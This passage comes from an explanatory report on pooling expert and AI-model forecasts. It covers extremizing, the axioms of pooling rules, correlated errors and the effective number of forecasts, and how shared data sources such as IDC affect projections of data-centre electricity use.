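| Completely | 1 | 10% |
| Partly | 1.5 (for example) | 14% |
| Not at all | 3 | 33% |

Forecasters often use 50% as the starting estimate, which pushes the average towards 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. With d = 3, that would turn the experts' 10% into 0.14%, although all three had found reasons for optimism. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) gives a similar example, in which it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Extremizing should raise that forecast because it is above 20%.

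They also extend the idea to quantities:

pooled forecast = starting estimate + α × (average forecast − starting estimate)

Fay, Gil and Hana's mean forecast was 683 TWh. If the starting estimate is 450 TWh and α is 1.3, the pooled forecast is 450 + 1.3 × 233 = 753 TWh. If the starting estimate is 800 TWh, it is 648 TWh. The experts' forecasts are the same in both cases, so whether the pooled forecast is above or below their mean depends on the organiser's choice of starting estimate.

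Satopää and Ungar prove that a weighted average of different forecasts is underconfident, even if each forecast is well calibrated. A forecaster with little information stays close to the starting estimate, and so does an average of several such forecasts, even though the forecasters together have enough information to move further from it. The proof assumes that the forecasts differ only because the forecasters have different information, so it doesn't cover overconfident experts.

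Satopää and Ungar tested extremizing on simulated forecasters and on 1,030 measurements of the strength of concrete. In the concrete test, statistical models played the part of the experts and each saw only some of the data, such as the amounts of cement and water. The models had either no data in common or half of it:

| Test | Information | α | Squared error of the plain average | Squared error after extremizing | Reduction |
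|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Separate | 5.0 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 73% |
| Simulation | Mostly shared | 1.3 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 6% |
| Concrete | Separate | 1.7 | 156 | 133 | 14% |
| Concrete | Half shared | 1.4 | 177 | 170 | 4% |

The results from real data are more informative than the simulation, because the simulation uses the same assumptions as the theory. Extremizing helped in all four tests, but much less when the forecasters shared information.

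On the Metaculus questions, extremizing with d = 1.55 from a starting estimate of 50% improved the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111. Starting from 36%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", improved it to 0.106. These results somewhat overstate the improvement, because both the 1.55 and the 36% came from the same questions they were tested on. Too much extremizing can also make forecasts worse. On a slightly smaller set of Metaculus questions, a factor of 2.5 did worse than no extremizing on the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

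An organiser normally needs many past forecasts with known outcomes to choose the extremizing factor. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) describes a method that instead uses only the forecasts themselves to estimate how much each expert knows and how much their knowledge overlaps. But the method assumes that the experts are calibrated, and forecasts can also be similar because experts copied each other. Forecasters of data-centre electricity often share shipment data and published projections, so there is little case for extremizing their average without evidence that they worked from different information.

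### Why no rule meets every requirement

Philosophers and statisticians also compare pooling rules by listing the properties, or axioms, that a good rule should have. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, discuss these:

| Axiom | Requirement | Rules that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | If all experts have the same distribution, the group adopts it | Linear, logarithmic |
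| Eventwise independence | The group's probability for an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event | Linear |
| External Bayesianity | News that everyone receives has the same effect whether the experts update before or after pooling | Logarithmic |
| Individualwise Bayesianity | News that one expert receives has the same effect whether she uses it before pooling or the group uses it afterwards | Multiplicative |

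The multiplicative pool multiplies the experts' probabilities without taking a root, then rescales them. It treats each expert's forecast as separate evidence.

The axioms conflict when there are more than two possible outcomes, because unanimity and eventwise independence together allow only the linear pool, which fails external Bayesianity unless one expert has all the weight. For example, suppose two experts give a site a 20% and an 80% chance of opening on time. They then learn that the developer has secured a grid connection, which is twice as likely if the site will open on time as if it won't. If they pool first, the linear pool gives 50%, and the news raises it to 67%. If they update first, their probabilities become 33% and 89%, which average 61%. The geometric mean of odds gives 67% in either order.

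Eventwise independence and unanimity also rule out giving specialists more weight on questions in their own field, such as a grid engineer on power and a chip analyst on chips. Dietrich and List explain that weights which vary between events can produce probabilities that don't add up correctly.

The unanimity rule is questionable when experts have separate evidence. If several experts each reach 90% from a much lower starting point and for different reasons, the group should be more than 90% sure. If they all read the same report, the group should stay at 90%. Dietrich and List therefore recommend the logarithmic pool for shared information and the multiplicative pool for private information. They think the linear pool is justified as a fair procedure, but not as the best use of evidence.

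That last judgement is too harsh if the experts rely on rival models and only one of them is right. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that different rules are exactly correct in different situations. For two experts who say 30% and 80%:

| Situation | Correct rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two forecasts applies, and each is equally likely to be the right one | Mean of probabilities | 55% |
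| The experts have independent evidence, but both exaggerate its strength twofold in log-odds | Geometric mean of odds | 57% |
| The experts have independent evidence, are well calibrated and started from 50% | Multiply the odds | 63% |

All three results are above 50%, so a test that only counts correct yes-or-no calls would give the rules the same score. However, a utility that builds a power line only if the probability is at least 60% would build it based on the third result but not the other two.

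By the same reasoning, if Fay, Gil and Hana had completely separate evidence, and the organiser had no prior view about the logarithm of electricity use, the multiplicative pool of their forecasts would have a median of 638 TWh and an 80% range of 530 to 768 TWh. That range is less than a third as wide as the linear pool's, which runs from 349 to 1,150 TWh. The organiser can't choose between the two ranges from the three forecasts alone, and has to ask the experts what data and models they used.

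### Screening studies by quality

Another approach is to discard weak estimates before combining the rest. Kamiya and Coroamă (2025), in *Data Centre Energy Use*, reviewed more than 100 publications for a group of governments that cooperate on energy efficiency. They graded the studies from "low" to "very high", although no global study received the top grade. The table shows the estimates and projections of the world's data-centre electricity use in 2023:

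| Grade | Studies | Range, all scenarios | Average of base cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 480–2,000 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Low-medium to high | 22 | 190–560 TWh | 335–400 TWh, depending on the grade |
| High | 8 | 210–440 TWh | 335 TWh |

Most of the narrowing comes from removing the seven studies with the lowest grade, all of which extrapolated electricity use from rough indicators such as internet traffic. The distinctions between the other grades matter less, because even the low-medium studies averaged 387 TWh.

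Screening gives some studies a weight of zero, much like the minimum calibration score in Cooke's model. But Cooke's model scores experts' answers to test questions, while Kamiya and Coroamă judged studies' methods and data. They had planned to use fixed criteria, but the studies were too varied, so each of them graded every study subjectively and they then discussed their differences until they agreed. This assumes that two specialists can recognise a good method without knowing the true answer, and that a study's result didn't influence its grade, although their procedure did not hide the results from them. If graders mark down studies with surprising numbers, the remaining studies will agree even if they are all wrong.

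They checked the result in two other ways. Adding up regional estimates gave 290 to 470 TWh, and data from 60 of the largest operators gave 300 to 380 TWh. The second check is stronger because it relies on companies' reported electricity use, although it still required an estimate for the rest of the market. They chose 300 to 380 TWh as their final range.

The studies graded "high" are also not all independent. For example, the IEA's 2017 estimate and a 2020 paper by Eric Masanet and colleagues both extend the same Berkeley model. The IEA's later estimates use both, and a study by the International Telecommunication Union relies mainly on the 2017 estimate.

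A good grade for estimating past electricity use doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Kamiya and Coroamă graded the telecommunication union's study "high" for its 2015 and 2020 figures, but "low-medium" for the extrapolation behind its 2030 projection of 411 TWh. Another study with a "high" grade, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 2030 scenarios ranging from 725 to 2,100 TWh.

Pooling formulas don't strictly apply to such scenarios, because the formulas need probabilities and the scenarios have none. Averaging the scenarios treats them as equally likely, which the forecasters never claimed. The average also depends on how many scenarios a forecaster publishes. Suppose a report has three scenarios, at 400, 600 and 1,100 TWh, with a mean of 700 TWh. Adding a second high-growth scenario at 1,000 TWh raises the mean to 775 TWh, even though the forecaster's expectations haven't changed.

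Kamiya and Coroamă partly avoid this by averaging only the base cases. That is reasonable if each base case is a best estimate, but some only project what would happen if current policies continued. An organiser who wants a pooled distribution could ask the modellers how likely they think each scenario is. If they won't say, she can assign the probabilities herself, as long as she presents them as her own.

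## How much do many forecasts tell us when their errors are correlated?

Nine forecasters who tend to be wrong in the same direction can provide less information than two independent ones. The loss depends on the correlation between their errors, written as rho. Rho is 0 if knowing one forecaster's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if their errors always move together.

### The effective number of forecasts

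Take n equally good forecasters whose errors average zero and have a standard deviation of s, and let every pair have the same rho. The variance of the sum of their errors contains s² once for each forecaster, and rho × s² once for each of the n × (n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

variance of the average = (s² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1) × rho)

The average of m independent forecasts would have a variance of s² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of forecasts:

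effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × rho)

Nine forecasts whose errors have a correlation (rho) of 0.6 are worth 9 ÷ 5.8, or about 1.6 independent ones. As more forecasts are added, this equivalent number approaches 1 ÷ rho, so it can never rise above 1.7. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and worked out the limits on their precision and value.

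| rho | 3 forecasts | 9 forecasts | 100 forecasts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The limit exists because averaging reduces only the errors that forecasters don't share. Suppose nine forecasts of data-centre capacity each have a typical error of 20 GW, with rho = 0.6. Each error then has a common part of about 15.5 GW and an individual part of about 12.6 GW, whose squares add up to 20². Averaging reduces the individual part to 4.2 GW but leaves the common part unchanged, so the average still has a typical error of about 16 GW.

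A planner who had only the nine forecasts would see a spread of about 12.6 GW. If she assumed the forecasts were independent, she would give their average a typical error of 4.2 GW, which is almost four times too small. The spread doesn't show the common error, so she has to estimate rho from past errors or from what she knows about how the forecasters work.

### Why the best weight can be negative

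If forecasters differ in quality, equal weights are no longer ideal. For two forecasters with error sizes s₁ and s₂, the weights that minimise the variance are:

first weight = (s₂² − rho × s₁ × s₂) ÷ (s₁² + s₂² − 2 × rho × s₁ × s₂)

second weight = 1 − first weight

Let Ivan's error size be 1 and Jun's be 2:

| rho | Ivan's weight | Jun's weight | Variance with best weights | Variance with equal weights |
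|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

Ivan's forecast alone has an error variance of 1. When rho is 0.5, Jun's forecast adds nothing to Ivan's. When rho is 0.8, Jun's forecast helps as much as it would if its errors were independent of Ivan's, but only if it gets a negative weight.

Jun's weight is negative because Jun tends to make the same mistakes as Ivan, only larger. If the true capacity is 100 GW and Ivan forecasts 110, Jun's forecast will be 116 on average. The gap between them suggests that both are too high. The best weights give 1.33 × 110 − 0.33 × 116 = 108 GW, which is closer to the truth than either forecast, while the plain average is 113 GW.

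### Why equal weights often win anyway

In practice, the organiser has to estimate rho, and small samples give poor estimates. If Ivan and Jun have each made ten past forecasts and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, a 95% confidence interval for the true rho runs from about 0.34 to 0.95. Jun's best weight could therefore be anything from 0.09 to −0.75. If the true rho is 0.34 and the organiser gives Jun a weight of −0.33, the variance will be 1.62, which is slightly worse than equal weights (1.59) and much worse than using Ivan alone.

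The problem grows with the size of the panel. With nine forecasters, the organiser has to estimate 36 pairwise correlations and nine error sizes, and a forecast for 2030 provides only one outcome to estimate them from. Equal weights need no estimates, and they are exactly right for any rho if all the forecasters are equally good and every pair has the same correlation. An organiser who thinks the forecasters are roughly similar therefore loses little by using equal weights.

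*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested correlation-based weights on the votes of nine AI models that judged short texts. These weights beat a simple majority vote on one dataset but did worse on another.

### Shared evidence, shared methods and copying

Forecasters can agree because they are all close to the truth. But there are also three ways in which they can agree without being right:

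| Cause | Example | What the second forecast adds |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Two analysts buy the same data on chip shipments | Whatever else the second analyst knows |
| Shared method | Two analysts have different data, but both assume that AI chips last five years | A check on the data, but not on the assumption |
| Copying | One analyst publishes another's figure | No new information about capacity |

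Shared evidence, copying and shared methods can all produce the same rho, but they call for different responses. Shared evidence should count once, and a copied forecast should not count as a separate one. If the forecasters share a method, another forecast made with that method won't help much, even if it uses excellent data, so the organiser should look for someone who works differently.

AI forecasters can also copy other forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found a correlation of 0.994 between forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the prediction-market prices it had been shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but a correlation that high leaves little room for independent information in the model's forecasts. A planner who averaged the model's forecast with the market price would be counting the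 price almost twice.

Errors can also be correlated when forecasters share nothing. If a financial crisis stopped construction in 2028, nearly every forecast for 2030 would turn out too high, including those from people who had never seen each other's work. A high rho therefore doesn't prove that forecasters copied each other, but the formula for the effective number still applies, because averaging can't remove this error either.

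### Correcting for shared information

A plain average of forecasts gives shared evidence too much weight. Suppose three equally reliable surveys estimate capacity at 130, 100 and 130 GW. One analyst sees the first and second surveys, another sees the second and third, and each forecasts 115 GW. The average of their forecasts is also 115 GW, but someone who had seen all three surveys would forecast 120, because the average counts the shared survey twice. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how a decision-maker should combine opinions that overlap in this way.

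The organiser often doesn't know what the experts share. Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed asking each person for two numbers: their own estimate, and a prediction of the average of everyone else's estimates. The simplest version of their correction is:

corrected estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction)

For example, three panellists have all read a public report that says 100 GW. Each also has private evidence that is as reliable as the report, and gives the two equal weight:

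| Panellist | Private evidence | Own estimate | Prediction of the others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 GW | 110 GW | 105 GW |
| Second | 140 GW | 120 GW | 110 GW |
| Third | 160 GW | 130 GW | 115 GW |
| Average | 140 GW | 120 GW | 110 GW |

The third panellist knows that the others have read the report. She doesn't know their private evidence, so her best guess for it is her own estimate of 130 GW. She predicts that their estimates will average 115 GW, halfway between 100 and 130.

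The corrected estimate is 120 + (120 − 110) = 130 GW. This equals the average of the four pieces of evidence (100, 120, 140 and 160 GW), so here the correction gives exactly the right answer. With a much larger panel, the private evidence should get almost all the weight and the ideal answer would be close to 140 GW, so this version of the correction would be too small.

Like extremizing, the method moves the average away from a common starting point, but the panellists' answers determine how far. It doesn't need past forecasts with known outcomes, which makes it attractive for questions about 2030, but it needs panellists who have a good idea of what the others know. It also can't detect a shared method. If the private evidence was too high because all three panellists made the same wrong assumption about chip life, the correction would make the forecast worse. If everyone just repeated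 the public report, the estimates and predictions would both be 100 GW and the average wouldn't change.

### Do followers add evidence?

Philosophers have debated the similar problem of whether a non-specialist should be more confident in a claim because many experts accept it. In 2001 Alvin Goldman argued that additional experts should not raise this confidence if they are what he called non-discriminating reflectors. Such followers would agree with their leader whether the claim was true or false, so their agreement is not evidence for it.

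David Coady and Jennifer Lackey replied that real followers are rarely like this. Coady pointed out that a follower may be good at choosing whom to believe, so the choice of leader can itself be evidence. Lackey argued that an expert can rely on someone else's word and still watch for signs that it is wrong.

A yes-or-no example shows how much this can matter. An expert who is right 80% of the time says that a site will open on time, and the listener had previously thought the chance was 50%. A second expert then agrees:

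| Second expert | Agrees if the first is right | Agrees if the first is wrong | Chance that the site opens on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower who always agrees | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Follower who does some checking | 95% | 70% | 84% |
| Independent expert, also right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 94% |

Goldman is right about the first follower and Lackey about the second, although the second adds much less than an independent expert would. Satopää and colleagues' model gives a similar result for experts whose evidence overlaps. Suppose two well-calibrated experts start from 50%, each have 30% of the information that will decide the outcome, and both forecast 70%. The combined probability stays at 70% if they have the same evidence, but rises to 77% if they share half of it and to 92% if they share none.

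The formula for the effective number supports both sides, depending on how many experts have already given their views. With rho = 1, any number of experts is worth one, as Goldman argued. With rho = 0.6, adding a second expert raises the effective number from 1 to 1.25, a worthwhile gain, but adding a tenth raises it by only 0.01. Coady and Lackey are right that a partly dependent expert can add something, but a long list of such experts is hardly better than a short one.

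The formula treats each forecaster's accuracy as known, so it doesn't cover Coady's point about choosing a leader. Suppose a planner thinks a source is equally likely to be right 80% or 60% of the time. She should give its answer a 70% chance of being right. If she learns that someone who picks the better source three times out of four relies on it, she should raise this to 75%. The follower's choice is evidence about the source's quality, but it adds no new evidence about data centres. If many followers chose the source because it was famous, their choices would be correlated too.

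### AI models as forecasters

AI models can now produce forecasts about as good as those of skilled people. Metaculus regularly compares a team of its best human forecasters with a team of AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, because equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points.

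Bots are also cheap to run, so an organiser could ask hundreds of them about data-centre capacity in 2030. But a team of all 274 bots in the Metaculus comparison did much worse than the ten best, losing to the professionals by about 12 points per question. Many of the extra bots were probably weaker forecasters. Correlated errors, which several researchers have measured, are another reason to expect little from large teams.

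Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about 568 Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three models overestimated the probability of "yes" on average. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested small models on quiz questions and found a correlation of 0.70 between copies of one model and 0.40 between models from different families. Kohli's nine judges, from seven companies, had a correlation of 0.39.

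| Test | Task | Models | rho | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro, three companies | Forecasting | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Begin and colleagues, copies of one model | Quiz questions | 10 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues, different families | Quiz questions | 10 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, seven companies | Judging texts | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Only Spiro's figure comes from forecasts, and it probably overstates how much the models' reasoning has in common. Spiro measures error as the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. If three models all give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, all three have an error of 0.7, even if 70% was the correct probability. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these come from other research on different questions.

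The other tests avoid this problem because their questions already had answers. Kohli found that when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

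### Why models make the same mistakes

Training is part of the explanation. Developers commonly adjust a model towards answers that people prefer. Begin and colleagues found that the correlation between copies of the same model rose from 0.56 before this step to 0.80 after it. A larger model showed a similar increase. Telling copies to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

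Choosing models from different companies may help less than it seems. In Kohli's test, pairs of models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the average for pairs from different companies. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlations between models from the same company, but it also found them between models that were individually accurate. An organiser who picks the best model from each company could therefore end up with a panel of models that make the same mistakes.

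The errors of human forecasters could also become more correlated if they consult the same chatbots. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but Spiro could explain this shift by the crowd and the models both moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated.

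### Choosing a panel of models

A model that makes different mistakes from the others can improve a combined forecast more than a more accurate model would. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model. The best team included xAI's Grok 4, which ranked third on its own. Replacing it lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, while replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because those two gave very similar forecasts. The researchers, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, chose and scored the teams on the same 113 questions, so the exact numbers may differ on new questions.

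In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used separate questions to set the weights. In 11 of 16 groups of models, a pair of weaker models together matched or beat the strongest one. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so some of these pairs may have done so by luck. Adding more models to a pair did not consistently help.

These studies can learn weights because models can answer hundreds of past questions. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) fitted weights for 15 models on 160 questions and tested them on 94 newer ones. Nine of the weights were negative, as Jun's was. The size of a model's weight depended more on how independent its errors were than on its accuracy. The weighted forecast had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain mean. The improvement is large, but answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so the weights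 mostly made up for the panel's poor forecasts. The models could not search the internet, which put them at a disadvantage on recent events.

When forecasting data-centre capacity, models that can search would probably all find the same published projections. The organiser could give each model different documents instead. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that this avoids herding and leads to more substantial revisions than giving every model the same evidence.

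Adding a person may help more than adding models. With Spiro's correlation of 0.77, ten equally good models are worth about 1.26 independent forecasts, so the last nine add only 0.26. Adding an equally accurate human forecaster whose correlation with each model is 0.3 raises the total to 1.70 if her forecast gets about 41% of the weight. If the organiser gives all eleven forecasts equal weight, the total is 1.40.

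## Do forecasts of AI infrastructure rest on the same data?

Many forecasts of AI infrastructure rest partly on the same data. Berkeley Lab, the IEA, Deloitte and Accenture all use data from one market-research firm, IDC, and the banks Goldman Sachs and Jefferies built on earlier figures from the IEA and McKinsey. EPRI, BloombergNEF and S&P Global start from data centres instead of chips, so when one of them agrees with a chip-based forecast, that is stronger evidence than agreement between forecasts that share data. But the same project can appear on several lists of planned data centres.

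### Where the numbers came from before the AI boom

Mytton and Ashtine (2022), in *Sources of data center energy estimates*, traced the inputs of 46 publications from 2007 to 2021, which contained 258 estimates of data centres' energy use. Their summary reports several percentages side by side, but these are not all shares of the same thing:

| Finding | Percentage | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| Cited IDC | 43% | The 46 publications |
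| Cited the network-equipment company Cisco | 30% | The 46 publications |
| Appeared in a peer-reviewed publication | 31% | The sources they cited |
| Had a broken web link | 11% | The sources they cited |
| Lacked enough detail for a reader to find | 10% | The sources they cited |

Of the 46 publications, 20 cited IDC and 14 cited Cisco. Some cited both, so between 20 and 34 relied on at least one of the two companies. The summary's figure of 676 sources is a count of links between publications and sources, separated by type of data, so a source that one paper used for both servers and storage counts twice.

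The 43% may understate how much the field depended on IDC, because Mytton and Ashtine looked only at the sources that each publication cited directly. For example, twenty publications cited work by the researcher Jonathan Koomey. If one of them took its server numbers from Koomey, and Koomey had taken them from IDC, it would not count as a user of IDC.

Much of the evidence was also old or hard to check. Readers could not locate about a fifth of the sources, and 65% of the sources dated from 2015 or earlier. IDC's data is private, so even a reader with a full reference might have to pay to see the numbers.

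### What today's forecasts use

IDC is still the most important data supplier. Smith and colleagues bought its data on shipments of servers and AI chips for Berkeley's 2026 report. They also used data from S&P Global and from Omdia, another market-research firm. Omdia's data covers, for example, how many chips go into each server, how much power Google's and Amazon's chips need, and how much of the power goes to training.

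The IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) names IDC as the source for the stock of equipment and how it operates. According to Kamiya and Coroamă, Deloitte used IDC's assumptions for its projections to 2030. Accenture's *Powering the future of US data centers* (2025) lists IDC alongside the research firm Gartner, the US Energy Information Administration and financial institutions.

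| Forecaster | Starts from | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | Equipment | IDC, Omdia, S&P Global |
| IEA, 2025 | Equipment | IDC, scientific literature |
| Deloitte, 2024 | Equipment | IDC |
| Accenture, 2025 | Equipment | IDC, Gartner, government statistics, financial institutions |
| Goldman Sachs, 2024 | Another forecast | IEA estimate for 2022, Cisco's projections of computing work, expected shipments of AI servers |
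| Jefferies, 2024 (US) | Another forecast | McKinsey's figures, as cited by the energy company NextEra |
| Blanford and colleagues at EPRI, 2026 | Data centres | Sites operating, under construction and planned in each state |
| BloombergNEF, 2026 | Data centres | Project pipeline, with expected chip sales in a second scenario |
| S&P Global, 2026 | Data centres | Its own tracking by 451 Research |
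| Epoch AI, 2026 | Data centres and chips | Satellite images of large sites, its own estimates of chip sales |

As the table shows, Berkeley counts chips, while EPRI and BloombergNEF count data centres. Shared data therefore can't fully explain the agreement found earlier between EPRI's middle scenario and the Berkeley and BloombergNEF forecasts. But EPRI and BloombergNEF may count many of the same projects, so the three forecasts are closer to two separate pieces of evidence than to three.

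EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) makes a similar comparison with Berkeley's previous report, from December 2024, and finds the two broadly consistent despite their different methods. This is useful evidence, although many forecasts would fit within Berkeley's 2028 range of 325 to 580 TWh. Both methods would also miss a sudden cut in spending by large technology companies, which would reduce chip orders and construction together.

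### Forecasts built on other forecasts

Some forecasts reuse numbers from earlier ones. The IEA's estimates of past electricity use came partly from a Berkeley model. Kamiya and Coroamă's notes on methods show that Goldman Sachs started its 2024 forecast from the top of the IEA's range for 2022, and that the Gas Exporting Countries Forum, a group of gas-producing states, then took its historical numbers from Goldman Sachs.

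Goldman Sachs projected that the world's data centres would use 740 to 1,400 TWh in 2030, and the Forum projected 770 to 1,570 TWh. The Forum's forecast started from Goldman Sachs's figures, so their rough agreement is not independent.

A growth rate can spread in the same way. EPRI's 2024 report, in its highest scenario, and Jefferies's forecast both had US data-centre demand growing by 15% a year. Both drew on McKinsey, which did not disclose how it made its US projections. McKinsey soon raised its own forecast, so anyone relying on an early version would have had an outdated number. In January 2023 it expected US data centres to have 35 GW of capacity in 2030, and by September 2024 it expected more than 80 GW. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* shows a further increase in December 2024.

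The LEAP panel's forecast of hyperscale capacity may similarly depend on IDC data, because its baseline came from the IEA, which gets its data on installed equipment from IDC.

Researchers also use well-known forecasts to check their own. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) projects that six large operators will use 239 to 295 TWh in 2030. To test this, the paper takes the IEA's world total of 945 TWh, assumes that hyperscale sites use 70% of it, and assumes that the six companies account for 40% of hyperscale activity:

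945 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 265 TWh

The result falls inside the projected range, and the paper describes this as agreement with independent forecasts. But the result depends on the two assumed shares. If the six companies had 50% of hyperscale activity, the result would be 331 TWh, well outside the range.

The test also shows little more than a direct comparison of growth rates would. The paper estimates that the six companies used 118 TWh in 2024, which is 28% of the IEA's world total of 415 TWh for that year. Multiplying 70% by 40% also gives 28%, so the test in effect holds the companies' share constant and checks whether the paper's forecast growth is similar to the IEA's, which it is.

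### The same supplier, but 220 TWh apart

Sharing a supplier and a method does not force forecasters to agree. Berkeley and the IEA both use IDC's data in bottom-up models, yet their forecasts for the United States in 2030 differ by about 220 TWh:

| Forecaster | 2024 | 2030 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2025 | about 185 TWh | 425 TWh | 240 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | 192 TWh | 649 TWh | 457 TWh |

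The two forecasts give nearly the same figure for 2024. Almost all of the gap between them comes from growth after 2024, which is nearly twice as large in Berkeley's forecast.

The IEA and Smith and colleagues probably used different editions of IDC's data. The IEA's slides from February 2025 cite IDC figures from 2024, while Smith and colleagues used information available up to November 2025. The data's coverage may also have changed. The chip data behind Berkeley's 2024 report included only graphics processors (GPUs), whereas the new data also includes custom AI chips such as Google's. These custom chips add roughly 100 TWh to Berkeley's forecast for 2030, which could explain almost half of the gap if the IEA's data left them out.

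Disagreement between forecasts doesn't prove that they're independent either. Suppose IDC overestimated future chip sales in every edition. Berkeley's forecast and the IEA's would then both be too high, even though they are 220 TWh apart. Averaging the IEA's lower number with Berkeley's higher one wouldn't remove the error, because both contain it.

### What happens when IDC changes its numbers

Smith and colleagues compared several editions of IDC's chip data, dating from late 2023 to December 2025. IDC cut its forecast of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half in the more recent editions. Its forecast of revenue from these chips rose substantially between the middle and end of 2025.

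The two changes are compatible because chips are becoming larger and more expensive. Market analysts forecast revenue first, then divide it by an average price to estimate the number of chips. An invented example shows how the two can move in opposite directions:

| | Old forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $400 billion | $500 billion |
| Average price | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Chips | 20 million | 10 million |
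| Power per chip | 1 kW | 2.2 kW |
| Total power | 20 GW | 22 GW |

The number of chips halves, but the total power they need rises by 10%. A forecaster who updated the number of chips but not the power per chip would get 10 GW, less than half the right answer.

IDC tries to avoid this problem by converting future high-end GPUs into equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip, based on the number and size of the dies (pieces of silicon) in each chip. Factories can only make so many dies, so their total output is easier to predict than the number Nvidia will put in each future product. Power use also depends on die size, so Smith and colleagues could model all these future chips as B300s.

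IDC also revised its past figures. Lower reported GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024 were one of the main reasons Berkeley reduced its estimates of electricity use for those years. Forecasts that start from Berkeley's older estimates will keep the old numbers until someone updates them.

Even so, Berkeley's forecast for 2028 hardly changed. The new figure is 464 TWh, close to the middle of the earlier range. Smith and colleagues modelled fewer GPUs and assumed that servers answering users' requests were less busy, but they also added custom chips and raised the power ratings of new servers. These changes largely offset each other, so the stable total doesn't show that the original inputs were right.

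An error in a shared dataset also shifts the forecasts that use it in the same direction, so they can be wrong and still agree. In Berkeley's model, 15% fewer AI chips means about 11% less electricity use in 2030. Suppose two forecasters use the same chip data in similar models and predict 600 and 650 TWh. If the true number of chips is 15% lower, their forecasts should have been about 534 and 579 TWh. Both forecasts were at least 66 TWh too high, but the 50 TWh gap between them would not have revealed the error. This kind of common error limits the effective number of forecasts, however many forecasters buy the data.

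Comparing IDC with Omdia partly shows how uncertain the shipment data is. Omdia forecasts many more custom chips worldwide than IDC, although Omdia's count may include chips that are not for AI. To get closer to Omdia's figures, Smith and colleagues tested a scenario with 15% more custom chips, which added only 15 TWh. But a second data provider is not a fully independent check, because analysts who track this market rely on server makers' production plans, chip factories' spending and memory chip output. If a large manufacturer gave several research firms the same overoptimistic plan, all of their forecasts could be too high.

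### One project, several connection requests

Forecasts that start from planned data centres don't use IDC's data, but many depend on developers' requests to connect to the grid. Developers often file several requests for one project. Each utility that receives one may include the project in its own forecast, so anyone who adds those forecasts together may count it more than once.

Suppose a developer plans one 500 MW data centre, which has a 60% chance of being built, and applies to three utilities. The expected demand is 300 MW:

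| How each utility counts the request | In each forecast | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 500 MW | 1,500 MW |
| At 60%, the chance that the project gets built | 300 MW | 900 MW |
| At 20%, the chance that it gets built in that utility's area | 100 MW | 300 MW |

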